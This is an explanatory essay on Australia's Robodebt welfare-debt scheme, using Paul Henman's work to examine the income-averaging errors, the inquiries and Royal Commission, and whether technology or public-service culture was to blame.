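# Paul Henman on Robodebt and the lessons for governing public sector AI

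## Robodebt, the Royal Commission and Henman's part in the debate

Robodebt is the common name for an automated scheme that the Australian government used between 2015 and 2020 to pursue people for alleged welfare overpayments. The scheme compared tax records with the income people had declared to Centrelink, the agency that pays social security benefits, and turned many mismatches into debts. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to demand documents and testimony, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal. Paul Henman, an Australian sociologist of digital government, had been analysing it since 2017. He now works on how governments and social services should assess artificial intelligence (AI).

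Henman is Professor of Digital Sociology and Social Policy at the University of Queensland. According to his university profile page, *Professor Paul Henman*, he has degrees in computer science as well as sociology and social policy, and has worked in the public service. He is a chief investigator of the Australian Research Council (ARC) Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society and leads its work on social services. Automated decision-making is the use of computer systems, based on fixed rules or machine learning, to make or help make decisions about people. Henman was studying such systems in government long before Robodebt, and his book *Governing Electronically* came out in 2010.

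### From budget measure to legal defeat

The practice of checking welfare records against tax records dates to 1991, according to *Debt by design* (Whiteford, 2021). In the years before Robodebt, the Department of Human Services (DHS), which ran Centrelink, picked out about 20,000 files a year where an overpayment looked most likely. An officer then read each file, contacted the person and, if the discrepancy remained, asked the employer for detailed pay records.

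The Royal Commission's overview of the affair, which the Tasmanian Times reprinted in *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), describes how that practice changed. The Liberal-National Coalition had won office in September 2013 with budget control and debt reduction second on its list of priorities. DHS staff drew up a plan to review far more discrepancies with far fewer officers. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy and law, warned that the method of calculation might not comply with the legislation. The plan went to ministers in February 2015 in a minute that recorded DSS's view that the law would have to change. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, signed the minute on 20 February. By 3 March the version for Cabinet stated that no legislation was required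 and did not mention the disputed method.

That method was income averaging: dividing a person's annual taxed income evenly across the fortnights of the year and treating the result as what they earned in each. Cabinet approved the measure, and the May 2015 budget included it in a package that the government expected to save $1.7 billion over five years. (All sums here are in Australian dollars.)

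DHS ran pilots in 2015, but only about 40 per cent of the people it wrote to made contact. It nevertheless launched the online version, the Online Compliance Intervention, in a limited release in July 2016 and in full that September, without properly evaluating the pilots. People who received a letter now had to go online and explain the discrepancy. If they confirmed the annual figure or gave no satisfactory explanation, the system could average that figure and raise a debt. The last stage of the limited release had involved around 1,000 people, but after September DHS was sending 20,000 notices a week. It renamed the programme twice in later years, but Whiteford judges that it stayed essentially the same.

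By Christmas 2016 the press and social media carried many reports of people with demonstrably wrong debts, some of whom had first heard of the debt from a debt collector. That December the Australian Council of Social Service, the peak body for community welfare organisations, wrote to the minister setting out the faults. By 27 January 2017, according to its own figures, DHS had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system. The Commission identifies this as the point when the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme.

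Two inquiries in 2017 might have settled whether Robodebt was lawful. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported in April. He found many technical problems but accepted that the system calculated debts accurately from the information it had. DSS had at first withheld its 2014 legal advice from him, and when he pressed for it, gave an explanation that the Commission found to be untrue. Ministers then cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful, including to counter a Senate committee's adverse findings. Terry Carney, a legal academic who sat part-time on the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, had ruled against Robodebt early in 2017, in what the University of Queensland describes as the first of five such decisions. DHS corrected the individual cases it lost there but otherwise went on as before. In August 2018 an outside law firm told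 DSS that averaging in this way was not permissible, but the advice stayed in draft and nobody acted on it.

Two Federal Court cases ended the impasse in 2019. Madeleine Masterton filed the first in February, and DHS recalculated her debt in the hope of avoiding a ruling. Deanna Amato filed the second in June. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence that the person's earnings had been steady. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop raising debts on averaged data alone. It settled Amato's case, and the settlement came with a declaration by the court that averaged income information could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. There was no contested judgment, although news reports, including AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down*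 (2023), often say that the Federal Court struck the scheme down.

A class action began on the day of the November announcement. The Solicitor-General advised the government that it was bound to lose on a central claim, and in May 2020 the government promised to refund or cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. It closed the scheme on 30 June and settled the class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start.

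### The Royal Commission

The new Labor government set up the Royal Commission on 18 August 2022, keeping an election promise. It appointed Catherine Holmes, a retired Chief Justice of Queensland, as commissioner (IPAA Queensland, *Unpacking the Robodebt Royal Commission*, 2023). Her terms of reference covered how and why the scheme came about, how officials and ministers handled complaints about it, its use of private debt collectors, and its human and economic effects.

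Hearings ran from October 2022 to March 2023, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel* (2023). The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reports 303 hours of evidence from 115 witnesses, 1,099 submissions and more than 958,000 documents that the government was compelled to produce. There was so little direct evidence of what had happened that Holmes had to reconstruct much of the story from emails and briefing papers, which she quotes at length. She also obtained expert reports, including one from Whiteford and one from the consultancy Deloitte on the use of data and automation.

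In her report of 7 July 2023, Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Her central legal finding was that the Social Security Act ties a person's entitlement to what they actually earned in each fortnight, so an average could not establish a debt without other evidence. She also found that people inside the departments had known of the problem. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, she concluded that one senior DHS official, Mark Withnell, deliberately misled Cabinet in 2015 and that DSS officials misled the Ombudsman in 2017. She found that Morrison had failed in his duty to make sure that Cabinet was properly informed and that the proposal was lawful.

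The Commission found that Robodebt frightened and humiliated people, and that some borrowed money or drained their retirement savings to pay. Two mothers testified about sons who had died by suicide after receiving Robodebt demands, and the Commission knew of a third death that appeared to follow from one of the scheme's letters. Holmes was confident that there had been others, though she accepted that nobody could reliably count them. Centrelink staff also suffered. One witness described hearing suicide attempts over the phone and later being diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder. The scheme also harmed people who did owe money, because they often could not find out how much they owed or why.

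Holmes placed her referrals of individuals for possible civil or criminal action in a sealed chapter, which the government has since released. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) announced its findings on the six people referred to it, in *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026). The NACC found that Withnell had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by misleading DSS officers, and that Serena Wilson, a former DSS deputy secretary, had done so by misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four, including Morrison. *'Grossly disappointing': robodebt victim's despair* (Wilson and Brown, 2026) reports that the NACC ruled out referring anyone for criminal charges.

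### What the figures count

Published accounts give different figures for the size of Robodebt, mostly because the figures measure different things. The largest, 866,857, comes from the original plan. It is the number of possible overpayments that officials meant to review for the financial years 2010-11 to 2012-13, not the number of people or debts.

The overview in the Tasmanian Times gives a figure of about 381,000 people, who between them received $746 million in refunds. This is a minimum for the number affected, because it covers only people who had paid money towards an averaged debt and got it back, not those whose debts the government cancelled before they had paid anything. The higher figures are attempts to include that second group. A 2022 Senate committee report, *Accountability and justice*, estimated that about 433,000 people had faced illegitimate debts. On the day Holmes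 reported, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese put the number at about 526,000, while his minister Bill Shorten, in the transcript *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra* (2023), spoke of 433,000 people identified in the Federal Court and "tens of thousands of others". The 470,000 in JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023) is the number of debts, not people. The Commission's findings do not support the claim that more than 381,000 people received refunds, although the scheme affected more people than that.

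The Commission puts the total debt that the government wiped out at $1.751 billion. Shorten described roughly that sum as debt "either written off or refunded", which indicates that it includes the $746 million in refunds, so adding the two figures would count the refunds twice.

The 2020 class action settlement appears in some reports as $112 million and in others as $1.2 billion. Whiteford's breakdown reconciles them: the government agreed to repay $720 million it had already collected, drop claims for another $398 million and pay $112 million in compensation, legal costs included. The parts add up to $1.23 billion, but only the $112 million was new money for the people affected. The rest was their own money coming back, or demands that the government gave up. (His $720 million is an earlier figure for the refunds that the Commission later put at $746 million.)

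Successive budgets forecast that the scheme would save $4.772 billion between 2014-15 and 2021-22, but the Commission estimates that it saved $406 million. Running the scheme, suspending it and winding it back cost $971 million, leaving a net loss of about $565 million. Holmes did not try to estimate the cost of the wider damage to society.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) lists 57 recommendations, or 56 if only the numbered ones are counted. Those 56 are numbered by chapter, and the last is an unnumbered proposal to repeal a section of the Freedom of Information Act that protects Cabinet documents.

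### Fixed rules, not machine learning

Robodebt's computer applied rules that people had written in advance. The rules were to compare two income figures, ask for an explanation, divide the annual amount into fortnights and calculate the supposed overpayment. A machine-learning system instead gets its rule by fitting a model to past examples, and its builders may be unable to explain why it produced a given answer. Both count as automated decision-making. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a chapter from a Senate inquiry into AI, says that such systems existed before AI and include simple formulas for calculating a rate of payment.

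Some commentators concluded that Robodebt holds no lesson about AI, or even the opposite of the usual one. Anton van den Hengel, in the Centre for Augmented Reasoning's *Robodebt Needed More AI, Not Less* (2023), pointed out that Holmes's report had found no AI in the scheme, only human decisions that automation applied at scale. That description of the software is correct, so Robodebt cannot be used as evidence of how machine-learning models go wrong, for instance by absorbing bias from their training data.

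Two arguments suggest that Robodebt matters for AI in government, even though its calculation was simple. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) argues that simple systems can carry prejudice too, since Robodebt's design incorporated a political view of welfare recipients as likely cheats. Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* observes that it took Senate hearings, court cases and a Royal Commission to work out what the scheme had been doing, whereas it might never be possible to learn how an AI system reached its decisions. If outsiders needed years to expose a simple calculation, a system that was harder to understand would presumably have been harder to challenge in the same departments. This inference is reasonable, but it rests on one case and depends on how much of the failure came from the software rather than the institutions around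 it.

### Henman's contributions since 2017

Henman first wrote about the scheme in a 2017 conference paper, while DHS was still raising averaged debts and more than two years before the government conceded. In 2023 he made two submissions to the Royal Commission, one in his own name and one from the ARC Centre, with Henman as first-named author and Carney among his eleven co-authors. That year he also joined Carney and the public law scholar Yee-Fui Ng on a University of Queensland panel about the Commission's report and its implications for automated decisions in public administration.

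Henman's fullest published discussion of Robodebt is a 2025 article in the *Australian Journal of Social Issues*, "Robodebt cultures and useful idiots". He writes in its subtitle that Robodebt "was not a techno-failure".

Henman also studies AI and automation in current use. In 2024 he co-wrote a survey of automated decision-making by state and local governments in New South Wales, and a report on building a "trauma-informed" method for assessing algorithms, designed to take account of trauma among the people a service deals with and avoid causing or renewing it. In 2025 he published an analysis of the Queensland Government's framework for assessing AI risk and contributed to a submission on federal law reform for automated decisions. The trauma-informed project produced a finished AI assessment toolkit in 2026, which he and his colleagues have been piloting with human service agencies. He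 is also helping to build software for welfare rights lawyers to navigate Centrelink's data when a client contests a decision.

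## How the automated process broke legal and administrative safeguards

Henman's conference paper on Robodebt, *The computer says 'DEBT'* (2017), relied on press reports, two inquiries that had reported a few months earlier, and two decades of research into Centrelink's administration, law and computing. He had no access to the system or to the departments' internal documents. The Royal Commission later obtained those documents, and its findings support most of his account but correct parts of it.

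### From data match to debt

The process started with a data match that DHS had been running for years. DHS sent the tax office a file of people who had received income support, and the tax office returned what employers had reported paying them. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) gives the fullest early description of what followed. Ministers later cited this April 2017 report, by Acting Commonwealth Ombudsman Richard Glenn, in the scheme's defence. Glenn found that the match produced roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year and that Robodebt did not alter the match but changed what DHS did with the results.

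The system sent each person a letter, either to their last known postal address or to their account on myGov, the government's online portal. The letter set out the employer's figure and gave them 21 days to confirm or correct it online. A reminder followed after 14 days. If the person still did not respond, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period of employment that the employer had reported, calculated a debt and issued a notice. Recovery was automatic too. Centrelink withheld part of current recipients' benefits and passed former recipients' debts to private collectors. (Henman writes that it sold these debts on, but Glenn describes referrals, which DHS could take back.)

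People who replied could still receive a debt based on averaged income. DHS had asked them to "confirm" their income, and some confirmed it because the annual total was correct. Glenn describes a casual security guard, Mr S, who said he had claimed benefits only for periods when he had no work. He accepted the annual figure online and received a debt of $3,777.43, which DHS reduced to zero after he supplied more detail.

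Henman calls this a "system-level bureaucracy", a term from public administration research for an organisation whose software handles cases from start to finish. DHS had already automated some steps, but officials had still acted between them. Henman writes that the new process, once started, ran without any input from officials. This slightly overstates the automation, because Glenn found that the system referred a case to a compliance officer if it could not accept the person's evidence. People who did not respond, or who agreed with the figure, got no such check.

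### Two errors in the calculation

Henman identified two ways in which the system could raise a debt against someone who had declared everything correctly. One was a mismatch in employers' names. A worker might give Centrelink a shop's trading name while the employer reported to the tax office under its registered company name. The system then counted the job twice and doubled the person's income. Glenn found that the matching rules ignored small differences, such as a missing "Pty Ltd", but complainants had had problems with less formal names, such as "Maccas" for McDonald's. An officer could have resolved the mismatch with a business-number search or a phone call. The Commission's overview in the Tasmanian Times confirms that failed name matches duplicated people's earnings.

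Better matching software could have fixed that error, as Henman pointed out, but not income averaging, because the tax record lacked the information the law required. The Social Security Act requires income to be assessed each fortnight so that people get help when they are earning little, whereas the tax office needs only an annual total.

An invented example shows what averaging could do. Suppose a person earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the other 13 on benefits, truthfully declaring no income. The tax record shows $26,000 for the year. Spread over 26 fortnights, that is $1,000 in each. Now take a simplified income test that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar above $150. For each fortnight on benefits, the system calculates an overpayment of

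0.5 × ($1,000 − $150) = $425

and for all 13 fortnights a debt of

$425 × 13 = $5,525.

The person owes nothing. Averaging also lowers the income attributed to them in the fortnights when they were working, but this does not reduce the calculated debt, because they were not claiming benefits then. With the 10 per cent surcharge that DHS added in many cases, the demand would be $6,077.50.

The example assumes that the employer reported a full year's employment. Henman describes the averaging as annual, but Glenn and the Commission both found that the system used whatever period the employer had declared, which was often the whole financial year and sometimes less. If the employer in the example had reported the correct 26 weeks, averaging would have produced the right answer. But employers did not have to give dates more precise than the financial year. One of Glenn's complainants, Ms H, had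 left a job in November 2010, but the tax data showed her working there until the following June. She received a debt notice for $5,874.53, and DHS eventually accepted that she owed nothing.

Averaging could also favour the recipient. Under the same simplified test, someone on benefits all year who earns $300 one fortnight and nothing the next should lose $75 every second fortnight. Their average income is $150, so they would lose nothing under averaging. DHS told Glenn that it had never modelled how often its debts were too high or too low. But according to the Attorney-General's Department, DHS found in a 2014 analysis that just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from the amount that officers calculated by hand. This figure includes errors in both directions, so it does not mean that 95 per cent of people were overcharged, but it gave DHS reason to distrust the method before the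 scheme began.

Irregular earnings were normal among the people whose income DHS averaged. According to the ANU Reporter, Whiteford examined departmental data for the Commission and found that almost nobody with earnings had a completely stable income. Many had also been on benefits for only part of the year. Since 1980, governments had amended social security law more than 20 times to encourage recipients to take part-time and casual work, which made it even less plausible to assume steady fortnightly earnings.

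Henman concluded that the algorithm "failed to correctly apply the law". The Commission agreed, but found that officers could lawfully use averaging when other evidence showed that someone's income had been regular. DHS's own guidelines allowed it only after staff had tried every possible means of finding the actual figures, and warned that the result might be wrong, but Robodebt made it the default. In a June 2014 minute, DHS had justified wider use by citing a section of the Act that permits a form of averaging in specific circumstances. The Commission found that this was a complete misunderstanding of the provision.

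### Five changes to how Centrelink worked

Henman argues more broadly that automating a process also changes it. He lists five changes that Robodebt made to the way Centrelink treated people, beginning with the removal of officials. Under the old process, officers reviewed the minority of discrepancies that DHS selected as highest-risk, and could require an employer to hand over payroll records. Under Robodebt, DHS stopped using that power to calculate debts. Citing a whistleblower's account in *The Guardian*, Henman adds that DHS told staff not to intervene even when they suspected a debt was wrong. Glenn describes milder instructions, under which staff were to direct people online first and refer those in difficulty to a helpline. The Commission found that DHS wanted as little staff involvement as possible because its savings depended on it.

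Human checks could also fail. When Ms H asked for a reassessment, an officer wrongly decided that she had worked for the whole year. In December 2010, Centrelink had confirmed with her employer when she had left the job, but nobody looked at the record. Putting officials back into the process would therefore have helped only if they had the time and instructions to examine the evidence.

Robodebt also narrowed people's contact with Centrelink to an online form. Henman reports that they had to lodge appeals through a webpage that was sometimes out of order. Glenn lists other formal routes, including phone and post, but his case studies show people repeatedly sent back to the website. Ms D had payslips and a diary of her hours but could not work out how to enter her fortnightly earnings. The Commission found that DHS deliberately left the compliance team's phone number out of the initial letters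 to force people online. It also identified a legal problem that Henman had not raised. The letters told people that they "need to" supply information, but DHS seems never to have considered what legal basis it had for asking.

The third change was to treat people who did not respond as guilty. Henman cites DHS's admission that it sent more than 6,500 of 217,403 notices, only about 3 per cent, to outdated addresses. But in the 2015 pilots, some 60 per cent of people had not made contact after the first letter, so DHS could expect many people to stay silent for other reasons, such as not understanding the letter or thinking that their dealings with Centrelink were over.

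The system also added a 10 per cent surcharge when people did not respond, or when they reported no personal factors affecting their ability to declare their income. By law, the surcharge applied only to people who had refused or failed to provide information, or had knowingly or recklessly given false information, and who had no reasonable excuse. Henman invokes "innocent until proven guilty", a criminal law principle that fits an ordinary debt only loosely but suits the surcharge well. The Commission held that DHS needed compelling evidence of a breach before penalising anyone, and it found no sign that officials had considered this.

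Henman's fourth point is that Robodebt reversed the onus of proof, under which whoever claims a debt is owed must prove it. People had to document earnings from up to six years earlier, although Centrelink's website had advised them to keep payslips for only six months and some of their employers had closed. Henman also reports that the system did not use evidence already in Centrelink's files, as happened to Ms H. The law had not changed, and Carney (2018) argues that the practical onus of establishing a debt remained with Centrelink throughout, although DHS acted as though it had shifted.

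Finally, DHS withheld its calculations. The notices stated an amount without explaining it, so people could not tell that they needed to dispute the averaging. Front-line staff often could not explain the amount either. Mr J, another of Glenn's complainants, spent 47 minutes on one call about a debt of $92.28. DHS later conceded that various officers had been unable to tell him how it had calculated the debt.

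### The Ombudsman and the Senate in 2017

Glenn took a more favourable view of the calculations than Henman did. Henman briefly reports Glenn's finding that the algorithm worked correctly with appropriate data but substituted averages where data was missing. Glenn wrote that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS at the time". This is true of the arithmetic, but it is weak evidence that people owed the money, because the fortnightly income used for anyone who had not replied was a guess. Glenn noted that annual tax data lacked the detail needed to assess fortnightly entitlements, yet still concluded that the system's rules captured the legal requirements.

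He also rejected the common claim that Robodebt had a 20 per cent error rate. He explained that the figure was the share of people who turned out to have no debt after responding to a letter, and that it was similar under the old manual process. That similarity offers limited reassurance because the figure excludes people who never replied, however wrong their debts were. Under the manual process, an officer would normally have sought payroll records from these people's employers before raising a debt.

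In six of Glenn's case studies, DHS initially demanded between $1,441 and $5,875, but after reassessment the debts ranged from nothing to $610. These cases all came from people who had complained, so they don't show how common such large errors were.

The Commission found that the Ombudsman had decided not to question in his report whether averaging had legislative authority. DSS had falsely explained its 2014 legal advice by saying that DHS had since met the lawyers' concerns by letting people correct the tax data. The plan had included this from the start. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) quotes a further finding, from the Royal Commission's sealed chapter, that DSS deliberately withheld the instructions its lawyers had based the advice on. These would have shown that the lawyers had been considering essentially the same scheme.

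A Senate committee reached a much harsher conclusion in June 2017, although government senators dissented. Henman quotes its finding of a "fundamental lack of procedural fairness". Procedural fairness is the legal duty to tell people the case against them and hear them before deciding. The committee also found that people had paid money they did not owe, some by credit card, and that enforced repayments had left others unable to afford food for their children.

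### Would publishing the algorithm have stopped it?

Henman's main remedy is to require governments to publish clear documentation of any algorithm they use, such as flow charts and database specifications. This would cover the algorithm's purpose, operation, assumptions and data. He argues that outsiders should at the very least have access to the program's code, with comments explaining it.

A duty to publish the method's assumptions might have helped before the scheme began. The Cabinet proposal left out income averaging and stated that the way DHS assessed income would not change. Officials would have found that claim much harder to maintain if they had also had to list steady earnings as an assumption. DSS's lawyers had seen the legal problem as soon as their department asked them about the method.

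Openness about Robodebt's method achieved little once the scheme was running. Critics had worked out by early 2017 that DHS was averaging annual income, and Glenn's report described the process in detail, with copies of the letters and screenshots. One of his eight recommendations was that DHS tell people about averaging and warn them that it might be less accurate. DHS accepted all eight, and in April 2019, while DHS was still raising averaged debts, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) welcomed "significant progress" in carrying them out. The Ombudsman had again raised concerns about the legality of these debts in 2018, but according to the Commission, DHS persuaded him to leave the issue out of the 2019 report.

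By then the important secret was the legal advice, which neither a flow chart nor the code would have revealed. Code can show that a program spreads an annual figure over 26 fortnights, but not whether the Social Security Act allows it. Henman's list would have been stronger if it had required departments to state the legal authority for each step. The Commission addressed the two problems in separate recommendations. It recommended making algorithms and their rules available to independent experts, much as Henman had proposed, and attaching any legal advice about the need for new legislation to budget proposals.

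### Could individual appeals have stopped it?

Tribunal members could rule on whether averaging was lawful, and some rejected it, but few of the people affected took their case that far. Carney reports that appeals to the tribunal rose by 28.5 per cent in 2016-17, from 3,387 to 4,354. Even if Robodebt accounted for the entire increase, there was fewer than one extra appeal for every hundred of the 126,571 people who received a debt notice under the scheme in 2016.

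Winning an appeal did not protect other recipients. The tribunal's first tier did not publish its decisions, so other recipients and their lawyers could not easily rely on them. If DHS disagreed with a ruling, it should have referred it to DSS, which could have taken the question to a higher tier. DHS usually just corrected the individual debt. In one 2018 case, a tribunal member drew on Carney's article to rule that averaging was unlawful, and DHS did refer the decision to DSS. The referral led DSS to seek the outside legal advice that it left in draft.

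In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) studied how people and organisations commenting on a proposed Australian AI ethics framework understood contestability, the practical ability to challenge a decision and have it corrected. Respondents broadly agreed that it was about protecting individuals. Robodebt shows why that is too narrow, since each successful challenge left the method in place for everyone else. The proposed framework was broader and included a way to challenge "the use or output of the algorithm". People issued with Robodebt debts could sometimes get the output corrected, but the government kept using the algorithm until the Federal Court cases of 2019.

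Henman also called for new citizen rights, comparable to the privacy and data protection rights that followed earlier waves of computerisation. He did not specify what they should contain. The rights he says Robodebt violated, natural justice and due process, already existed in 2017. A new right would have stopped the scheme only if it let people challenge averaging itself and obliged DHS to apply the result to every debt calculated the same way.

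## Whether technology or institutional culture was to blame

DHS kept raising debts based on averaged income after tribunal members had ruled against it, so the calculation alone cannot explain Robodebt. In 2017, Henman focused on the algorithm and how it changed Centrelink's treatment of people. After the Royal Commission's hearings, he turned to the culture of the public service.

### Henman's position after the hearings

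On 1 March 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme published the joint submission by Henman and eleven colleagues in the name of the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (2023). The Commission's *Document library* dates Henman's personal submission to 7 July, the day Holmes reported.

Four days later the ARC Centre, also known as ADM+S, held a symposium in Sydney. According to the programme, ADM+S Centre's *After Robodebt* (2023), the organisers split the discussion of the public service between Pia Andrews, an adviser on public services at Amazon Web Services, who took IT systems, and Henman, who took culture. The programme does not record what he said. His speaker's biography mentions that he asked "career limited questions" while working in the public service from 1996 to 1999.

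Henman's main statement of his later view is his 2025 article "Robodebt cultures and useful idiots" (*Australian Journal of Social Issues*, volume 60, issue 1, pages 4 to 20), in which he argues, in the words of its subtitle, that Robodebt "was not a techno-failure". This account of his argument comes second-hand from Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a review of research on the scheme and the reforms since. Carney groups Henman with scholars of governance and administration, and cites the article for the idea of an "overly responsive" public service culture, "termed 'useful idiots'". Henman took the words "overly responsive", meaning too willing to do what ministers want, from Andrew Podger, a former public servant who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission. Carney does not explain whom Henman meant by "useful idiots", which normally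 refers to people who serve someone else's cause without understanding it.

### Did the software do what DHS asked?

Anton van den Hengel defended AI by arguing that automation had only applied human decisions at scale, which puts the blame on policy. A speaker quoted in GovTech Review's *AI not to blame for Robodebt failures* makes the same argument, describing AI as programs that "do what people ask them to". This is right about income averaging, since DHS specified that the system should spread an annual figure across fortnights when nobody supplied a better one, and the system did so. But the duplicated jobs were a technical failure, because nobody at DHS asked for a program that counted one employer twice when it had two names.

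Henman asked in 2017 whether the algorithm had performed as intended or as publicly described, and his short answer was no. He and van den Hengel disagree less than it seems, because they judge the system by different standards. The government had told the public that it was finding overpayments, and averaging did that badly, but DHS had ordered the use of averaging.

Whiteford argues that Robodebt was intentional, not a mistake in design or implementation. He wrote this in 2021, before the Royal Commission obtained the departments' papers, which support his argument about the scheme's main features. DHS chose averaging although it knew that DSS had objected, and it kept staff out of the process to save money.

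Graycar and Masters (2021) make a more serious charge in *A failure of artificial intelligence*. They call the process malign and believe it was meant, "directly or collaterally", to harm and stigmatise welfare recipients. The evidence for this is weaker. According to a summary of her preface that the foreign affairs department (DFAT) released under freedom of information law, Holmes remarks on how little thought anyone gave to the effect on recipients. That describes indifference more than malice. Officials could have intended to raise the debts without intending the distress, though they could hardly have been unaware of it after the complaints of December 2016.

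Other researchers take a socio-technical approach, treating a system as software plus the organisation, rules and people around it. In the working paper *Robodebt* (2023), Clarke, Michael and Abbas traced the failure to poor data-matching, faulty inference and a weak legal basis, and advised the sponsors of such projects to engage IT professionals. In the published version (2024), they examine the scheme's political and public service sponsors, the staff who used the system, and its "usees", the people it affected. IT professionals might well have fixed the matching, but the government already had expert advice on averaging from DSS's lawyers and disregarded it.

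Carney also cites a 2024 case study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues on the unintended consequences of flawed implementation. The word "unintended" fits the duplicated jobs but is a poor description of the averaged debts, because DHS's own analysis in 2014 had given the department reason to expect errors.

### Culture, ignorance and deceit

Holmes found much to support the charge that public servants were too responsive to ministers. DFAT's summary mentions dishonesty and collusion, as well as "the lengths to which public servants were prepared to go to oblige ministers" who wanted savings.

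Macdonald (2023) writes in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* that Tenille Collins, an assistant director in DHS's compliance branch, had reservations in 2014 about putting the proposal forward without testing it. Other public servants said they had felt silenced when they voiced concerns, and some left the service.

An over-responsive culture can explain why objections like Collins's had no effect, but it doesn't account for officials deliberately deceiving colleagues and a watchdog. If every official had wanted the scheme no matter how it worked, nobody would have needed to hide its method. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Withnell intentionally misled DSS officers while the two departments were preparing the Cabinet submission. It quotes the Royal Commission's sealed chapter, in which Holmes described him as a central figure in wording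 a proposal that left out averaging. Holmes also found that at a meeting on 16 January 2017, Wilson did not tell the Ombudsman's staff about the 2014 legal advice. DSS later gave the Ombudsman that advice along with newer advice from 2017, which Holmes found to be incorrect and influenced by pressure on the lawyer who wrote it.

Misleading people on purpose requires knowing the truth, but the social theorist Robert van Krieken, whom Carney quotes, stresses "systemic, wilful ignorance in the relationship between law, bureaucracy and politics". People are wilfully ignorant when they avoid finding out something that would oblige them to act. DSS's decision to leave its outside legal advice in draft in 2018 fits that description, as does DHS's failure to model how often its debts were wrong. Both accounts can be true, since a few officials knew enough to mislead others and many more could keep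 the scheme going by not asking questions.

Power to Persuade's *Efficiency isn't enough* traces this culture to New Public Management, a programme of reforms that brought market methods and outside contractors into government. It argues that neither individual malice nor institutional factors are a sufficient explanation. New Public Management may help to explain why DHS used private debt collectors and measured success by money saved. But it shaped the whole public service for decades, so it cannot explain why this particular scheme went ahead in 2015.

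The culture of the Australian public service cannot fully explain Robodebt either, because legal and political checks have also failed against automated welfare decisions in other countries, according to Carney. He cites the Dutch legal scholar Maarten Bouwmeester, who attributes those failures partly to political pressure for stricter welfare conditions and partly to a lack of interest in scrutinising government algorithms.

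Explanations based on culture can also make it seem that no individual was responsible. The National Anti-Corruption Commission, which heard from more than 40 witnesses, did hold two people responsible, Withnell and Wilson. But it examined only whether what six people had done at certain points in 2015, 2017 and 2018 met the statutory definition of corrupt conduct. It judged the facts on the balance of probabilities, a lower standard than a criminal court's. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because there was too little admissible evidence, and key admissions made during its investigation could not be used in a criminal trial.

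The two commissions also disagreed about some people. Holmes had found that another official, Catherine Halbert, knowingly engaged in conduct that was intended to mislead the Ombudsman or had that effect, but the NACC concluded that she had not acted corruptly. The NACC also cleared Morrison, but this does not refute Holmes's criticism that he failed to make sure Cabinet was properly informed, since a minister can fail in that duty without being corrupt.

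NBR's *New report puts ‘Robodebt’ scandal to bed, but smell lingers* criticised the NACC for taking no action. The state has so far borne the financial consequences. Carney notes that in June 2026 the Federal Court approved a settlement adding $475 million to the compensation from the original class action.

Holmes doubted that the public service could reform its culture by itself. Coade (2023) quotes her as writing that "culture is set from the top down" and that preventing another Robodebt would depend on the will of the government of the day. She also wanted politicians to lead a change in attitudes to people on welfare.

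Early signs from agency leaders were mixed. Daniel Casey and Maria Maley studied how the leaders of all 113 Australian Public Service agencies communicated with staff about Robodebt in the six months after Holmes's report. ANU's *Making sense of Robodebt’s failures is key to cultural reform* summarises their finding that a quarter of public servants heard nothing from their secretary or agency head. The study measured communication rather than conduct.

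The treatment of people who speak up is a more direct test. Neilson (2026), in *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement*, reports that in July 2026 an employee of Services Australia, the successor to DHS, alleged that she had been mistreated for taking part in the Royal Commission. If her allegation is true, staff could still suffer for speaking candidly about Robodebt three years after Holmes reported.

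### Cause, means and scale

The rival explanations conflict less once the cause of the unlawful debts is separated from how they were raised and how many there were. The cause was a decision to treat averaged income as proof of a debt unless the recipient could disprove it, and the software was the means of raising the debts. Officials made that decision to save money, and some of them then hid it from people who might have reversed it.

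Software also made the scheme's scale possible. At the old rate of about 20,000 files a year, officers would have needed 43 years to complete the reviews in the original plan. By late 2016, DHS was sending out about 20,000 notices a week. The government could have hired enough officers to do the work by hand, but their wages would have consumed much of the saving that justified the scheme. Without automation, therefore, this bad policy would have made little financial sense.

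Carney thinks it is a stretch to call Robodebt automated decision-making, because he sees it as little more than an old data match with the human investigation removed. But that removal was the change that mattered, because investigators had obtained the payroll records that could show a discrepancy had an innocent explanation.

Henman wrote in his 2017 paper that Robodebt was political from its origin, which is consistent with his phrase "not a techno-failure". He also wrote that algorithms change the administration they automate, and described five such changes at Centrelink. This second claim is consistent with the phrase only if "techno-failure" means a malfunction. A program can work as specified and still make an unlawful policy far more harmful, by removing the people who would have checked the facts and by treating silence as agreement.

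If Henman meant instead that the technology made little difference, he would contradict his earlier evidence. Carney's summary is too short to show which he meant. The narrower claim is easier to defend, although the duplicated jobs are an exception even to that.

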